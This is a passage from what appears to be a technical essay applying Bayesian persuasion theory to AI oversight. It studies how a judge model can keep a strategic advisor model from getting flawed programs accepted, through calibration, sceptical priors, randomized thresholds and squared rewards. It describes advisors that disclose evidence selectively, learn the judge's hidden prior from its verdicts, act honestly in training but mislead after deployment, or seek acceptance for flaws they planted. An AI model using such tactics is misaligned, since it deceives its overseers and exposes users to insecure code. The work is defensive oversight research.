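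The other standard remedy is feedback, in which the judge rules on questions with known answers and then learns how it did. The evidence that this works on people is mixed. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people intensive training in stating probabilities. Their calibration improved, mostly after the first round of feedback, and the improvement carried over to similar tasks but not to dissimilar ones. Less intensive training has been less effective. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football, and found that the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence in under half an hour. Martin and Mandel (2025) found that feedback did not improve calibration in two larger experiments,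 with 610 and 871 people, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*.

All of these experiments concern people's confidence in their own answers or forecasts, which differs somewhat from a prior for a class of claims. A judge could learn that 30% of programs are secure and remain overconfident about everything else. But calibration may fail to transfer in judges too. After their debates, Carro and colleagues tested some people on a different question about the same technology, to see whether correcting one belief would improve their answers to the other question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the test gave no evidence of an effect (p = 1.0). A developer should therefore draw the practice questions from the class of claims that the judge will evaluate.

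The practice questions also have to be a random sample of that class. Feedback is easiest to collect on programs that the judge accepted, because nobody runs the others, but those programs aren't a random sample. Suppose the developer uses only that feedback. A calibrated judge facing the advisor's best policy accepts 60 programs in a hundred, and half of those are secure. If the judge then took 50% as its new base rate, it would accept everything. Only 30% of the accepted programs would then be secure, so the judge would return to a base rate of 30%, and the cycle would repeat. Auditing a few rejected programs as well would prevent this.

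The developer also can't expect the advisor to correct the judge, since the single advisor in Carro and colleagues' experiments misled about as many people as it corrected.

### Testing the advisor's calibration instead

Perhaps the judge doesn't need a good prior if the advisor has to state a probability for each claim and the judge can check these forecasts against what later turns out to be true. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) analyses this arrangement for a judge with no prior. The judge takes the advisor's forecasts at face value as long as they have matched the past frequencies, and punishes the advisor heavily when they haven't.

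They illustrate the test with a weather forecaster. Each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, so the honest forecast is an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In a ten-day sample, these forecasts pass the test. Forecasts of 100% and 0% fail, because it doesn't always rain after a wet day. But a forecaster who blurs the truth by forecasting only 60% or 40% also passes, since it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast.

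Jain and Perchet prove that a sender who knows how the process works can gain exactly as much under this test as under Bayesian persuasion. In the running example, the advisor would announce "50% likely to be secure" for all the secure programs and 30 of the flawed ones, and "0%" for the other 40. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and a judge with a threshold of 50% would accept 60 programs. The calibration test replaces the commitment that the original model required, which makes the advisor's gain easier to achieve in practice. The judge needs forecasts that separate true claims from false ones, but a calibration test doesn't measure that, so an advisor that said "30%" about every program would also pass.

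A judge that learns purely by trial and error may do worse. Jain and Perchet consider receivers that mostly repeat whichever action has worked best so far. The sender can always get the persuasion payoff from such receivers, and sometimes more. Random slips by the judge are little protection. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) gives a condition under which the sender can secure almost its full payoff from a receiver whose choices are only approximately optimal, even if the receiver errs in the way that hurts the sender most.

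### Calibrating class by class

A judge that gives every program a 30% chance of being secure can be right on average but wrong about each of two equally large classes with base rates of 10% and 50%. A judge that swaps the two rates, starting at 50% for the first class and 10% for the second, does worse, though its average prior is still 30%. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts every program in the first class, including 90 flawed ones per hundred. In the second class, it wrongly accepts about six per hundred. Overall, 48% of its rulings are wrong acceptances. A judge calibrated in each class would wrongly accept 10 per hundred in the first class and 50 in the second, or 30% overall.

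The judge that gives every program a 30% chance would also wrongly accept 30% overall, since its extra mistakes in the first class are offset by fewer in the second. Knowing the class doesn't help this judge because both base rates are at or below the threshold. A calibrated judge facing a strategic advisor does only as well as it would with no evidence, and with no evidence it could do no better than reject every program in both classes.

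Calibrating the judge in each class helps when the classes lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the base rates are 10% and 70%, a judge that starts at 40% for every program wrongly accepts 40% of all programs, while one calibrated in each class wrongly accepts 20%. A developer with a limited audit budget should therefore spend it on separating the classes the judge should accept by default from those it should reject.

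Average calibration is even less useful when an advisor can choose which claims to submit, because an average over past claims doesn't protect the judge if the advisor changes the mix. If the advisor knew that the judge had confused the two classes, it would submit only programs from the first, and the judge would accept them all even though 90% were flawed.

*Multicalibration*, a standard from computer science, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection and at every level of confidence. The levels matter because a judge whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low can still look correct on average within a group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to language models that compare two answers. It treats a known bias as a gap between the judge's confidence in an answer and how often people prefer that answer, within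 an identifiable group of cases. Its method corrects the judge's scores afterwards and bounds the remaining bias for each group.

This protects only the groups that someone thought to list. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tries to find the others. It uses a language model's internal representations of its inputs to learn where the model is overconfident or underconfident, and finds regions of both kinds that aggregate checks miss. An advisor trained against the judge would be rewarded for finding the same regions.

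### A low prior is a high threshold

The strength of evidence a judge requires depends only on its threshold odds divided by its prior odds, so any change in the prior has the same effect as some change in the threshold. A judge with the wrong prior q rules exactly like a calibrated judge with threshold odds of

(t/(1 − t)) × (p/(1 − p)) / (q/(1 − q)).

In the running example, a judge that starts out 10% confident that a program is correct makes the same decisions as a calibrated judge that accepts only programs at least 79% likely to be correct. A judge that starts at 45% decides like a calibrated judge with a threshold of 34%, so it accepts some programs that are probably flawed.

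This explains why the sceptical judge in the first table is right 92% of the time and the calibrated judge 70%. The sceptic demands evidence that is nine times more likely for a secure program than for a flawed one. An advisor with perfect evidence can meet that demand only by exposing 62 of the 70 flawed programs.

Updating a judge's prior can also make its rulings worse. Suppose the code-writing system improves until 70% of its programs are secure, but the judge still assumes 30%. The advisor can pass off three in seven of the flawed programs as secure, so the judge wrongly accepts 13% of all programs and is right 87% of the time. If the developer corrects the judge's prior to 70%, the judge accepts every program and is right 70% of the time.

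A developer who wants a sceptical judge could give it a false prior or raise its threshold. Raising the threshold is usually better because the developer can keep the prior accurate as the base rate changes, and the judge's stated probabilities remain usable for other purposes. It also keeps the choice of how strict to be in one visible number.

### What scepticism costs

The 92% depends on the advisor having perfect evidence. Suppose instead that an honest advisor has a single test, which 90% of secure programs and 30% of flawed ones pass, and that it reports every result. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the calibrated judge's posterior to 56%, so it accepts. Out of every 100 programs, it correctly accepts 27 and correctly rejects 49, so it is right 76% of the time. The sceptic needs a ratio of 9 to accept, so it rejects every program, including all 30 secure ones, and is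 right 70% of the time.

A strategic advisor with the same test could report some of the failures as passes. The table shows how often judges with different priors are right in each case.

| Judge's prior | Strategic advisor, perfect evidence | Strategic advisor, imperfect test | Honest advisor, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 70% | 70% |
| 25% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
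| 30% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| 45% | 43% | 44% | 76% |

With an honest advisor, any prior from 25% up to nearly 88% leads the judge to accept the programs that pass and reject those that fail. With a strategic advisor, the best prior is the lowest one that the advisor's best evidence can still overcome. For this test that is 25%, where the judge needs a ratio of exactly 3 and the advisor would lose every acceptance by misreporting even one failure. But at 24% the judge rejects everything. Scepticism therefore works well only if the developer knows how good the advisor's evidence could be, and the developer often doesn't know this for claims that nobody else can check.

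Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, find the same weakness in harsher rules. In their model, the receiver commits to a decision rule before the sender chooses its evidence. One such rule, "shoot-the-agent", responds to anything short of the best available evidence with the action the sender likes least. In the running example, the judge would reject every program unless the advisor disclosed everything. An advisor that could disclose everything would do so, since 30 acceptances are better than none, and the judge would always be right. If the advisor couldn't, the judge would reject every program, however useful the available evidence was.

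Their alternative is a quota, in which the receiver fixes in advance how often to take each action. A judge with a quota of 30% would accept the 30 programs in every 100 that have the strongest evidence. The advisor then can't get more programs accepted by misleading the judge. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota minimises the worst-case loss of a receiver that knows neither the sender's bias nor what evidence the sender has. With the honest imperfect test, a quota of 30% makes the judge right about 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the sceptic and 76% for the calibrated judge.

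Their proof assumes that the sender shares the receiver's goal to some extent, even if its bias is very large. An advisor that cares only about acceptances doesn't meet this condition. Under a quota, such an advisor would have no reason to either mislead or inform the judge. Even a small reward for correct rulings would give it a reason to inform the judge.

### Keeping to a sceptical rule

A sceptical judge will sometimes have to reject claims that it has good reason to accept. Suppose the advisor shows clean scans for the 30 secure programs and 14 of the 70 flawed ones. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, so 68% of the programs with clean scans are secure. A judge that accepts them classifies 86% of all the programs correctly, while a judge that requires a ratio of 9 rejects them and classifies 70% correctly. But if the advisor expects the judge to accept weaker evidence, it has no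 reason to offer a ratio of 9, or even 5. It can lower the ratio to 7/3, the minimum that a judge using the true base rate would accept.

At that point, however, the judge is right 70% of the time whether it accepts the programs with clean scans or rejects them all. In a long relationship, it can therefore refuse without losing accuracy until the advisor improves its evidence. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes this kind of strategy, in which the receiver announces what would satisfy it and ignores the sender until the sender's policy meets that standard. A temporary refusal signals the receiver's dissatisfaction and pushes the sender to reveal more later. Refusing is harder when the advisor has improved its evidence only part of the way and the judge still has to say no.

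People can commit to a position by making sure they would lose something if they gave it up. Tsakas and colleagues discuss a regulator who must decide whether to keep an industry's tax break, when there is a 30% chance that keeping it is the right decision. Lobbyists choose what study to commission. The regulator publicly promises to abolish the tax break, so keeping it would damage her credibility. The lobbyists therefore have to commission a more informative study to persuade her.

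But she suffers the penalty for breaking her promise each time the study persuades her, and Tsakas and colleagues prove that this exactly cancels the benefit. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the penalty is 0.59. She then needs to be 79% sure before she keeps the tax break, and she is right 92% of the time instead of 70%. She also breaks her promise 38% of the time, so the penalty averages 0.22, which equals the value of the extra accuracy. She benefits overall only if she gains something when she keeps her promise, or if the penalty is random, so that the lobbyists can't be sure how much evidence they need.

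The developer of a model judge is in a better position, because it can write a threshold of 79% into the code and nobody is harmed when the judge accepts. The developer keeps the whole improvement from 70% to 92%, as long as it doesn't change the threshold when good claims start to fall short of it. During training, however, if none of the advisor's early evidence reaches the threshold, the judge rejects everything, and the advisor has no acceptances to learn from and can't discover that better evidence would succeed.

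### When the advisor and the judge disagree

So far the judge has been wrong about the base rate and the advisor has been right. Alonso and Câmara's model requires only that they disagree. Each side knows the other's prior but uses its own to predict what will happen. Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement doesn't give the advisor new ways to move the judge's beliefs, but it changes how often the advisor expects each result to occur.

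A calibrated judge's average posterior equals its prior under every policy. This no longer holds from the point of view of an advisor whose prior differs from the judge's. Full disclosure moves the judge's average belief to the true base rate. If that rate is 30%, the average rises from 10% to 30% for a sceptical judge and falls from 45% to 30% for an over-trusting one. Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a "skeptic" if the sender would prefer it to share the sender's prior, and a "believer" otherwise.

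Partial evidence moves the average part of the way. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own prior. The theorem requires conditions on how the possible states and the evidence are ordered, but these are easy to meet when a claim is simply true or false. The table shows the judge's average posterior after scans of increasing quality when 30% of programs are secure. A scan that is 80% accurate passes 80% of secure programs and 20% of flawed ones.

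| Judge's prior | After an 80% accurate scan | After a 95% accurate scan | After full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 45% | 40% | 33% | 30% |

The theorem matters most for advisors whose reward is the judge's stated probability rather than its verdict. With a calibrated judge, such an advisor earns the same on average whatever it discloses. If the judge is sceptical, with a prior below the base rate, better evidence always raises the advisor's average reward, so the advisor does best by disclosing everything. If the judge is over-trusting, with a prior above the base rate, better evidence always lowers the reward, so the advisor does best by withholding everything. With a base rate of 30%, full disclosure raises the average reward from 0.10 to 0.30 with the sceptical judge and lowers it from 0.45 to 0.30 with the over-trusting one.

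A developer could get the benefit of a sceptical judge without rejecting good claims by rewarding the advisor with the judge's stated probability, then correcting that probability for the judge's low prior before deciding whether to accept the claim. Suppose the judge starts at 10%. After a pass on the imperfect test, the judge gives a probability of 25%. Multiplying its odds by (3/7)/(1/9), the ratio of the base-rate odds to the judge's prior odds, gives a corrected posterior of 56%, so the developer accepts the program, as a calibrated judge would. The advisor has a reason to report the test honestly, and the rulings are right 76% of the time. This is a deduction from the two results, and it assumes that the judge weighs evidence correctly, that the developer knows the base rate, and that the advisor cares only about its reward.

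It also depends on the claim having only two possible states. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three, in which a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy whose benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He is already more optimistic than the politician, expecting 1.7 while she expects 1.1. She expects full disclosure to reduce his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. He thinks the chance of that is 40%, and she thinks it is 10%. If the pilot rules out 1.5, his estimate rises to 1.83, and otherwise it falls to 1.5. She therefore expects the pilot to raise his effort to 1.8 on average.

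Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states, a sender who wants a higher estimate can find a selective test of this kind for almost any pair of differing priors. So if a judge grades programs on a scale and the advisor's reward is that grade, the advisor may have a reason to disclose selectively, regardless of whether the judge's prior is too high or too low.

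## Randomizing the judge's prior or threshold

An advisor gains by misleading a calibrated judge because its payoff jumps at a threshold it knows in advance. A developer can remove the jump by drawing a new threshold at random for each claim after the advisor has submitted its evidence. If F(m) is the chance that the threshold is m or lower, a judge with posterior m accepts with probability F(m). The advisor's payoff then follows the curve F instead of a step. Since an advisor with a convex payoff discloses everything, the developer wants to choose a convex F, which is a curve that bends upwards.

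### Uniform and squared draws

In the simplest case, every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so F(m) = m. The advisor's expected payoff then equals the judge's posterior. Every reporting policy therefore gets the same acceptance rate, 30% in the running example, and the advisor is indifferent between informing and misleading the judge.

For the advisor to prefer informing, high thresholds must be more common than low ones. One way to do this is to draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 and use the larger as the threshold. The larger number is at most m only if both are, which has probability m × m, so F(m) = m². We call this the *squared rule*.

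The table shows the share of programs the judge accepts in the running example, for three policies of an advisor with perfect evidence.

| Advisor's policy | Fixed threshold of 50% | Uniform draw | Squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 30% | 9% |
| Selected scans | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Under the squared rule, every flawed program that the advisor passes off as secure makes the judge less likely to accept the secure ones. Suppose the advisor gives 10 flawed programs the same clean scans as the 30 secure ones. The judge's posterior that a program with a clean scan is secure falls from 100% to 75%, so it accepts 56% of the 40 programs, or between 22 and 23. The advisor gets five or six flawed programs accepted, but the judge rejects about 13 secure ones that it would otherwise have accepted.

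With perfect evidence, drawing the threshold at random causes no wrong rulings, because the advisor discloses everything and the judge's posterior is always 0% or 100%. The squared rule also works when most claims are true. At a base rate of 70%, a judge with a fixed threshold of 50% accepts every program without seeing any evidence. Under the squared rule, the advisor gets 49% of programs accepted by staying silent and 70% by disclosing everything.

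### The cost when evidence is imperfect

Suppose 30 out of 100 programs are secure, and the best available test passes 90% of secure programs and 10% of flawed ones. Then 34 programs pass, 27 of them secure, so a calibrated judge gives a program that passes a 79% chance of being secure. Of the 66 that fail, 3 are secure, so the judge gives a program that fails about a 5% chance.

A judge that rejects everything is right 70% of the time. Accepting all the programs that pass adds 20 points, because 27 are secure and 7 are not. Accepting all those that fail would subtract 60. The judge's accuracy is therefore

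70% + 20 points × (chance of accepting a pass) − 60 points × (chance of accepting a fail).

With an honest advisor and a fixed threshold of 50%, the judge accepts every pass, rejects every fail, and is right 90% of the time. A strategic advisor would report a third of the failures as passes. The judge would then be exactly undecided about each reported pass, and its accuracy would drop to 70%.

Under the squared rule, the advisor does best by reporting every result correctly. The judge accepts a pass with probability 0.79², or 63%, and almost never accepts a fail.

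| How the judge sets its threshold | Accuracy with an honest advisor | Accuracy with a strategic advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Uniform draw | 83% | 83% if it discloses, 58% if it stays silent |
| Squared rule | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The table shows what Bergemann and colleagues call *agency loss*, which comes from the advisor choosing worse evidence than it could, and *decision loss*, which comes from the judge committing to worse rulings than the evidence supports. A fixed threshold of 50% has no decision loss, but with a strategic advisor it has an agency loss of 20 points. The squared rule has no agency loss and a decision loss of 7.5 points, because the judge rejects 37% of the programs that pass. A steeper curve gives the advisor a stronger reason to disclose but increases the decision loss. With F(m) = m³, the judge is right 80% of the time.

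A fixed but sceptical rule can do better than the squared rule if the developer knows exactly how good the evidence is. A judge that starts at 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to accept a program, exactly what this test provides, so it is right 90% of the time with either advisor. But if the test passed 11% of flawed programs instead of 10%, the sceptical judge would reject everything and be right 70% of the time, while a judge using the squared rule would still be right about 82% of the time. With the squared rule, the developer doesn't need to know how good the evidence is, because the advisor prefers its most informative test, whatever that test is.

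*Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty about the advisor's tests without randomizing the threshold. Instead, the judge commits to a quota of approvals and a minimum standard of 50%. With a quota of 30% and the test above, the judge would accept 30 of the 34 programs that pass and be right about 88% of the time. But if the advisor reported a third of the failures as passes, it would still get 30 acceptances, and the judge would be right only 70% of the time. The paper assumes that an advisor who is indifferent between the two chooses what is best for the judge, an assumption the squared rule doesn't need.

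### A regulator who asks for legal advice

Economists came up with the idea of random thresholds by studying people who resist persuasion. Tsakas and colleagues give a lobbying example in which a regulator gains nothing from a fixed penalty for keeping an industry's tax break but gains from a random one. They prove that the best random penalty also makes the lobbyists commission a fully informative study.

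She can create such a penalty by asking lawyers whether she is allowed to keep the tax break. The lobbyists have to commission their study before the lawyers answer. If the lawyers say yes, she keeps the tax break whenever she is at least 50% sure that it is right. If they say no, the penalty for ignoring them equals the value of a correct decision, so she keeps the tax break only if she is certain that it is right.

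Suppose the two answers are equally likely. A study designed to leave the judge 50% sure in 60% of cases now succeeds in only half of those cases, or 30% overall. A study that reveals everything also succeeds 30% of the time, so the lobbyists are indifferent between the two. If they choose the fully informative study, she always decides correctly. She still incurs the penalty in 15% of cases, so her average payoff is 0.85, compared with 0.70 if she had not asked.

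The judge's best strategy is to have no penalty half the time and otherwise a penalty drawn uniformly between zero and the value of a correct decision. Her threshold is then 50% half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly between 50% and 100%. This strategy raises her payoff to 0.925.

A model judge isn't penalized for accepting, so both draws would give it 100% accuracy if the evidence were perfect and the advisor cooperated. With the imperfect test, the regulator's best draw fails because the advisor gets 27 acceptances in a hundred by reporting every result correctly and 28 by reporting a third of the failures as passes. This misreporting would reduce the judge's accuracy from 86% to 70%.

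The draw fails because half the thresholds are exactly 50%, so the advisor's payoff still jumps there. Drawing every threshold evenly between 50% and 100% removes the jump. The advisor then prefers to report correctly, and the judge is right 82% of the time with either kind of advisor. This is almost as accurate as the squared rule, and the judge never accepts a program that it thinks is more likely flawed than secure.

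### Drawing priors instead

Because a low prior has the same effect as a high threshold, a developer can also keep the threshold at 50% and draw the judge's prior. To imitate a calibrated judge with threshold s, the prior odds should be

base-rate odds × (1 − s)/s.

The table gives the matching priors for the squared rule at a base rate of 30%.

| Threshold to imitate | Share of draws at or below this threshold | Matching prior |
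|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% |
| 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 64% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 5% |

Three-quarters of the drawn priors are below the true base rate, and half are below 15%. A prompt can't reliably give a model a prior of 10% rather than 15%, so drawing the threshold in code is easier.

Drawing the judge's prior uniformly between 0% and 100% has a different effect from drawing its threshold uniformly. If the advisor says nothing, the judge accepts whenever its prior is at least 50%, which happens half the time. Full disclosure gets only 30% of the programs accepted. The payoff curve is concave, so silence is the advisor's best policy. At a base rate of 70%, the same draw produces a convex curve, so full disclosure is best.

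Randomizing over a few moderate priors also fails. Suppose the judge's prior is 20% or 40% with equal probability, so that it is right on average. If the advisor uses evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it persuades the judge only when the prior is 40%. The judge then accepts 77% of programs, but this happens half the time, so 38% of programs are accepted overall. If the advisor uses evidence with a ratio of 4, it persuades the judge at either prior, and 47.5% of programs are accepted.

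The advisor therefore plans for the sceptic, and the outcome is the same as if the judge always started at 20%. This is better for the judge than a fixed prior of 30%, which allows an acceptance rate of 60%, but the improvement comes entirely from the sceptic's lower prior, not from the coin flip. The advisor still misleads the judge about a quarter of the flawed programs.

The judge also has to start from the sceptical 20% prior often enough. If it does so less than about 38% of the time, the advisor does better by aiming at the more trusting version of the judge. If the judge is sceptical one time in five, the advisor gets 61% of programs accepted, slightly more than it would from a judge that always started at the true base rate, and the judge is right 57% of the time.

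### Receivers with private information

A sender may face an unpredictable receiver even if nobody randomizes. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) studies a receiver who chooses between two actions and has a private threshold. The sender knows only how likely each threshold is. The state can be any number between 0 and 1. For an AI advisor, it could be the probability that a program is secure given the best available evidence.

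If the sender cares only about getting its preferred action, the best disclosure policy depends on the density of the thresholds, meaning how common each value is. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that, for every distribution of states, full disclosure is best if the density rises as the threshold goes from 0 to 1, and silence is best if it falls. Full disclosure is therefore best under the squared rule, which has a rising density. The advisor is indifferent under the uniform draw because its density is flat.

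Real populations of judges are more likely to have a density that rises to a peak and then falls. For a large class of such densities, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the sender reveals the exact state when it is below some cutoff and sends the same message for every state above it. An advisor would report the exact quality of its weaker programs and describe all the others in the same way. The cutoff rises and the sender discloses more when receivers become stricter or when the sender cares more about their welfare.

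The paper applies this to a government that can ban news outlets. The government does best by allowing the loyal outlets and banning the critical ones. Readers then learn that things are bad if even a loyal outlet criticises the government, but when none does, they can't tell good times from merely acceptable ones.

The shape of the threshold's distribution therefore matters as well as its spread. If a developer set the threshold to the average of two random numbers instead of the larger one, the thresholds would cluster around 50%. An advisor with perfect evidence would then show clean scans for about 18% of the flawed programs, get 35% of all programs accepted, and leave the judge right 85% of the time. Under the squared rule, which uses the larger of the same two numbers, the judge is right 100% of the time.

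Kolotilin and colleagues also find that the sender can't do better by first asking the receiver for its threshold and tailoring the evidence to the answer, because showing every receiver the same evidence can achieve the same results. A judge with only two possible rulings therefore loses nothing by answering truthfully in a scheme that makes honesty in its interest. This equivalence fails when the receiver has more than two actions, so a judge that can also send a claim back for more evidence should be warier of such questions.

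The private information can also concern the claim itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge's private evidence, or evidence it gathers after hearing from the advisor, smooths the advisor's payoff. Smoothing alone doesn't make the advisor honest. Suppose that after seeing the advisor's evidence, the judge runs its own scan, which is right 80% of the time. The advisor's best policy is to divide the programs into a small group, where each is 80% likely to be secure, and a large group, where each is 20% likely to be. The judge accepts every program in the small group and those in the large group that pass its scan.

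The advisor's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 43%, and the judge is right 80% of the time, the same as it would be using only its own scan. Checking independently protects the judge's accuracy but gives the advisor no reason to improve it.

### Advisors that don't know the judge's prior

A developer might hope to get the benefits of randomization just by keeping the judge's prior secret. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) analyses a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for the worst possible one. In one example, a prosecutor has to collect evidence before learning which judge will hear the case, since many courts assign judges at random.

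When a claim is either true or false, the worst prior for the sender is the most sceptical one in the range. Suppose the advisor in the running example knows only that the judge's prior is between 10% and 45%. If it plans for the worst, it provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. A judge whose prior is actually 45% is then right 92% of the time, compared with only 43% if the advisor had known that prior.

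Kosterina proves that receivers are better off with an ignorant sender than with one who knows their prior exactly. She therefore suggests that prosecutors should have only limited information about who will judge their case. But making the sender even more ignorant doesn't always help the receiver, and it can hurt both sides. When there are many possible states, an ignorant sender hedges by recommending its preferred action in more of them, but with a lower probability in each. A judge may then convict people who are completely innocent, which would not happen if both sides shared a known prior.

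*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) applies similar reasoning to thresholds. The sender knows only the range and average of the judge's threshold, and plans as if an opponent who wants the sender to fail had chosen the distribution. A developer choosing how to draw thresholds is in roughly that opponent's position, but wants correct rulings, not just few acceptances.

Reinforcement learning rewards an advisor for its average result, whereas a cautious prosecutor might plausibly plan for the worst. If most judges in training started with a prior of 45%, training would favour evidence aimed at them, and the advisor would accept an occasional rejection from a sceptic.

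An advisor can also discover a secret prior if the judge keeps using the same one. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) gives an algorithm that does this using only the judge's choices. Suppose the judge's prior is 45% and the advisor knows only that it is below 50%. The advisor first offers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which is enough to persuade any judge whose prior is at least 25%. The judge accepts, so its prior is at least 25%. The advisor next tries a ratio of 5/3, which is enough if the prior is at least 37.5%, and so on. Each verdict halves the range, and after seven the advisor knows the prior to within half a percentage point.

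Li and Lin measure *regret*, the total payoff a sender loses by having to learn the prior instead of knowing it from the start. When the receiver has two actions, a refined version of the search keeps regret from growing faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Squaring the number of rounds adds only a fixed amount to that bound. In their model the prior is also the true base rate, but the basic search uses only the judge's verdicts, so it should work on a mistaken prior too.

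A private source of evidence is harder to learn about than a prior. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) consider a platform that can't see the review site its customers also consult. The platform knows the customers' prior and the quality of each product, and it observes what they buy. Its regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 3/4. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero, but halving that average takes about 16 times as many rounds.

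To prevent this kind of learning, the developer should draw a new threshold for each claim. Past verdicts then reveal only the rule for drawing thresholds. The squared rule does not need to be secret, because an advisor that knows it exactly still does best by disclosing everything. The developer must keep the next threshold secret, so the advisor should have no access to the random numbers and no chance to revise its evidence after the draw.

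### Separating the reward from the decision

The squared rule loses accuracy because the judge acts on its random thresholds and sometimes turns away good programs. But during training, nobody has to install a program just because the judge accepted it, so the developer can set the advisor's reward with the squared rule and make decisions with a fixed threshold of 50%.

The lottery is then unnecessary. Training pushes the advisor towards higher average reward, so giving it a reward of m² when the judge's posterior is m creates the same incentive as accepting with probability m². If the advisor responds only to this reward, it reports the imperfect test correctly. The judge then accepts every pass and rejects every fail, and is right 90% of the time instead of 82.5%.

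This separation is possible because developers choose the AI's reward, as Neyman noted in reply to Tadepalli's LessWrong question. A court can't choose what a prosecutor wants, and a regulator can't choose what lobbyists want.

The squared reward also works when the judge gives a grade on a scale. With three or more possible states, an advisor rewarded with the grade itself can gain from selective tests if its prior differs from the judge's. If the judge is calibrated and the reward is the square of the judge's expected grade, the reward is convex in the judge's beliefs, and the advisor does best by disclosing everything, however many states there are.

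The method still works when the judge's prior is somewhat wrong. With perfect evidence and a true-or-false claim, full disclosure is the advisor's best policy as long as the judge's prior odds are no more than twice the correct odds. At a base rate of 30%, this allows a prior of up to 46%. Even with a prior of 50%, the advisor would mislead the judge about only one flawed program in seven, which would raise its average reward from 0.300 to 0.306. If the advisor were instead rewarded for acceptances, a judge with that prior would accept every program.

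One way the separation can still fail is if the judge doesn't adjust to the advisor during training. The argument assumes that the posterior m is correct given the advisor's current behaviour. If the judge always assigns an 80% probability that a program with a clean scan is secure, an advisor that can produce a clean scan for every program earns 0.64 each time, however flawed the program. The developer has to keep checking how often programs with clean scans are secure and update the judge's probability to match.

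The same weakness applies to anything that sways the judge without being evidence, as Charlie Steiner objected on LessWrong. A trick that makes the judge 90% sure of a false claim earns a reward of 0.81, and the squared reward is larger for one near-certain false belief than for several mild ones. Steiner also suspected that convex rewards might help only in simple, low-impact settings, or might require the developer to already know which beliefs the judge should have. For a single claim, the squared reward doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require the judge to interpret evidence correctly.

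The reward can't make bare assertions credible either, because an advisor that can only assert still says "secure" every time. Randomizing changes which real evidence the advisor has an incentive to show, so it helps only when the judge can verify that evidence.

A training algorithm that compresses large rewards may straighten the curve. For example, taking the square root of m² gives m, which makes the advisor indifferent again. If the developer keeps training the advisor after deployment and counts users' acceptances as success, the original step returns.

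The most serious problem is an advisor that cares about the decision itself. It might report honestly while its reward depends on the squared rule, then mislead the judge once the fixed threshold determines which programs people install. With the imperfect test, the judge's accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%, and the developer would have found no sign of this in the training record.

If the advisor wants as many acceptances as possible, the developer can use the squared rule for real decisions too and settle for 82.5% accuracy. The rule doesn't make an advisor honest if the advisor wants flawed programs in particular accepted, perhaps because it put the flaws there. Full disclosure would get no flawed programs accepted, so the advisor would still use selected scans. With perfect evidence, the squared rule would reduce the number of flawed programs the judge accepts from 30 in a hundred to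 between 7 and 8, but the judge would also accept only that many secure ones.

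## Choosing a judge when the advisor may be honest

The squared rule's 82.5% accuracy is an improvement only if the advisor would otherwise have misled the judge. If the advisor is honest, a judge with a fixed threshold of 50% is right 90% of the time. Sceptical thresholds and penalties for exposed claims can also do harm when the advisor is honest. The choice of judge therefore depends on how likely the advisor is to be strategic.

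### How many strategic advisors justify a remedy

Suppose a developer uses many advisors. A share s of them are strategic, and the judge can't tell which. All the advisors have the same test as before, which passes 90% of secure programs and 10% of flawed ones. Honest advisors report every result. Strategic advisors always report a pass, as long as the judge accepts programs with a reported pass.

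When s is small, the honest advisors keep those reports credible. If a fifth of the advisors are strategic, the judge hears of about 47 passes in every 100 programs instead of 34. Some 58% of those programs are secure, so it accepts them all. Accepting every failure would cost the judge 60 points of accuracy, so its accuracy is

90% − 60 points × s

until s reaches one third. At that point a reported pass leaves the judge exactly undecided, and it is right 70% of the time, as it would be if it rejected everything. If s is higher still, the strategic advisors have to admit some failures, and the judge's accuracy stays at 70%.

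The formula gives 82.5% when s is one in eight, but a higher s does not necessarily make the squared rule better. A strategic advisor is honest under that rule only because misreporting damages its own credibility, and in a mixed pool most of the damage falls on the honest advisors. When one advisor in eight is strategic, strategic advisors that always report a pass get 42% of their programs accepted under the squared rule, compared with 22% if they were honest. They therefore misreport, and the judge is right only 75% of the time.

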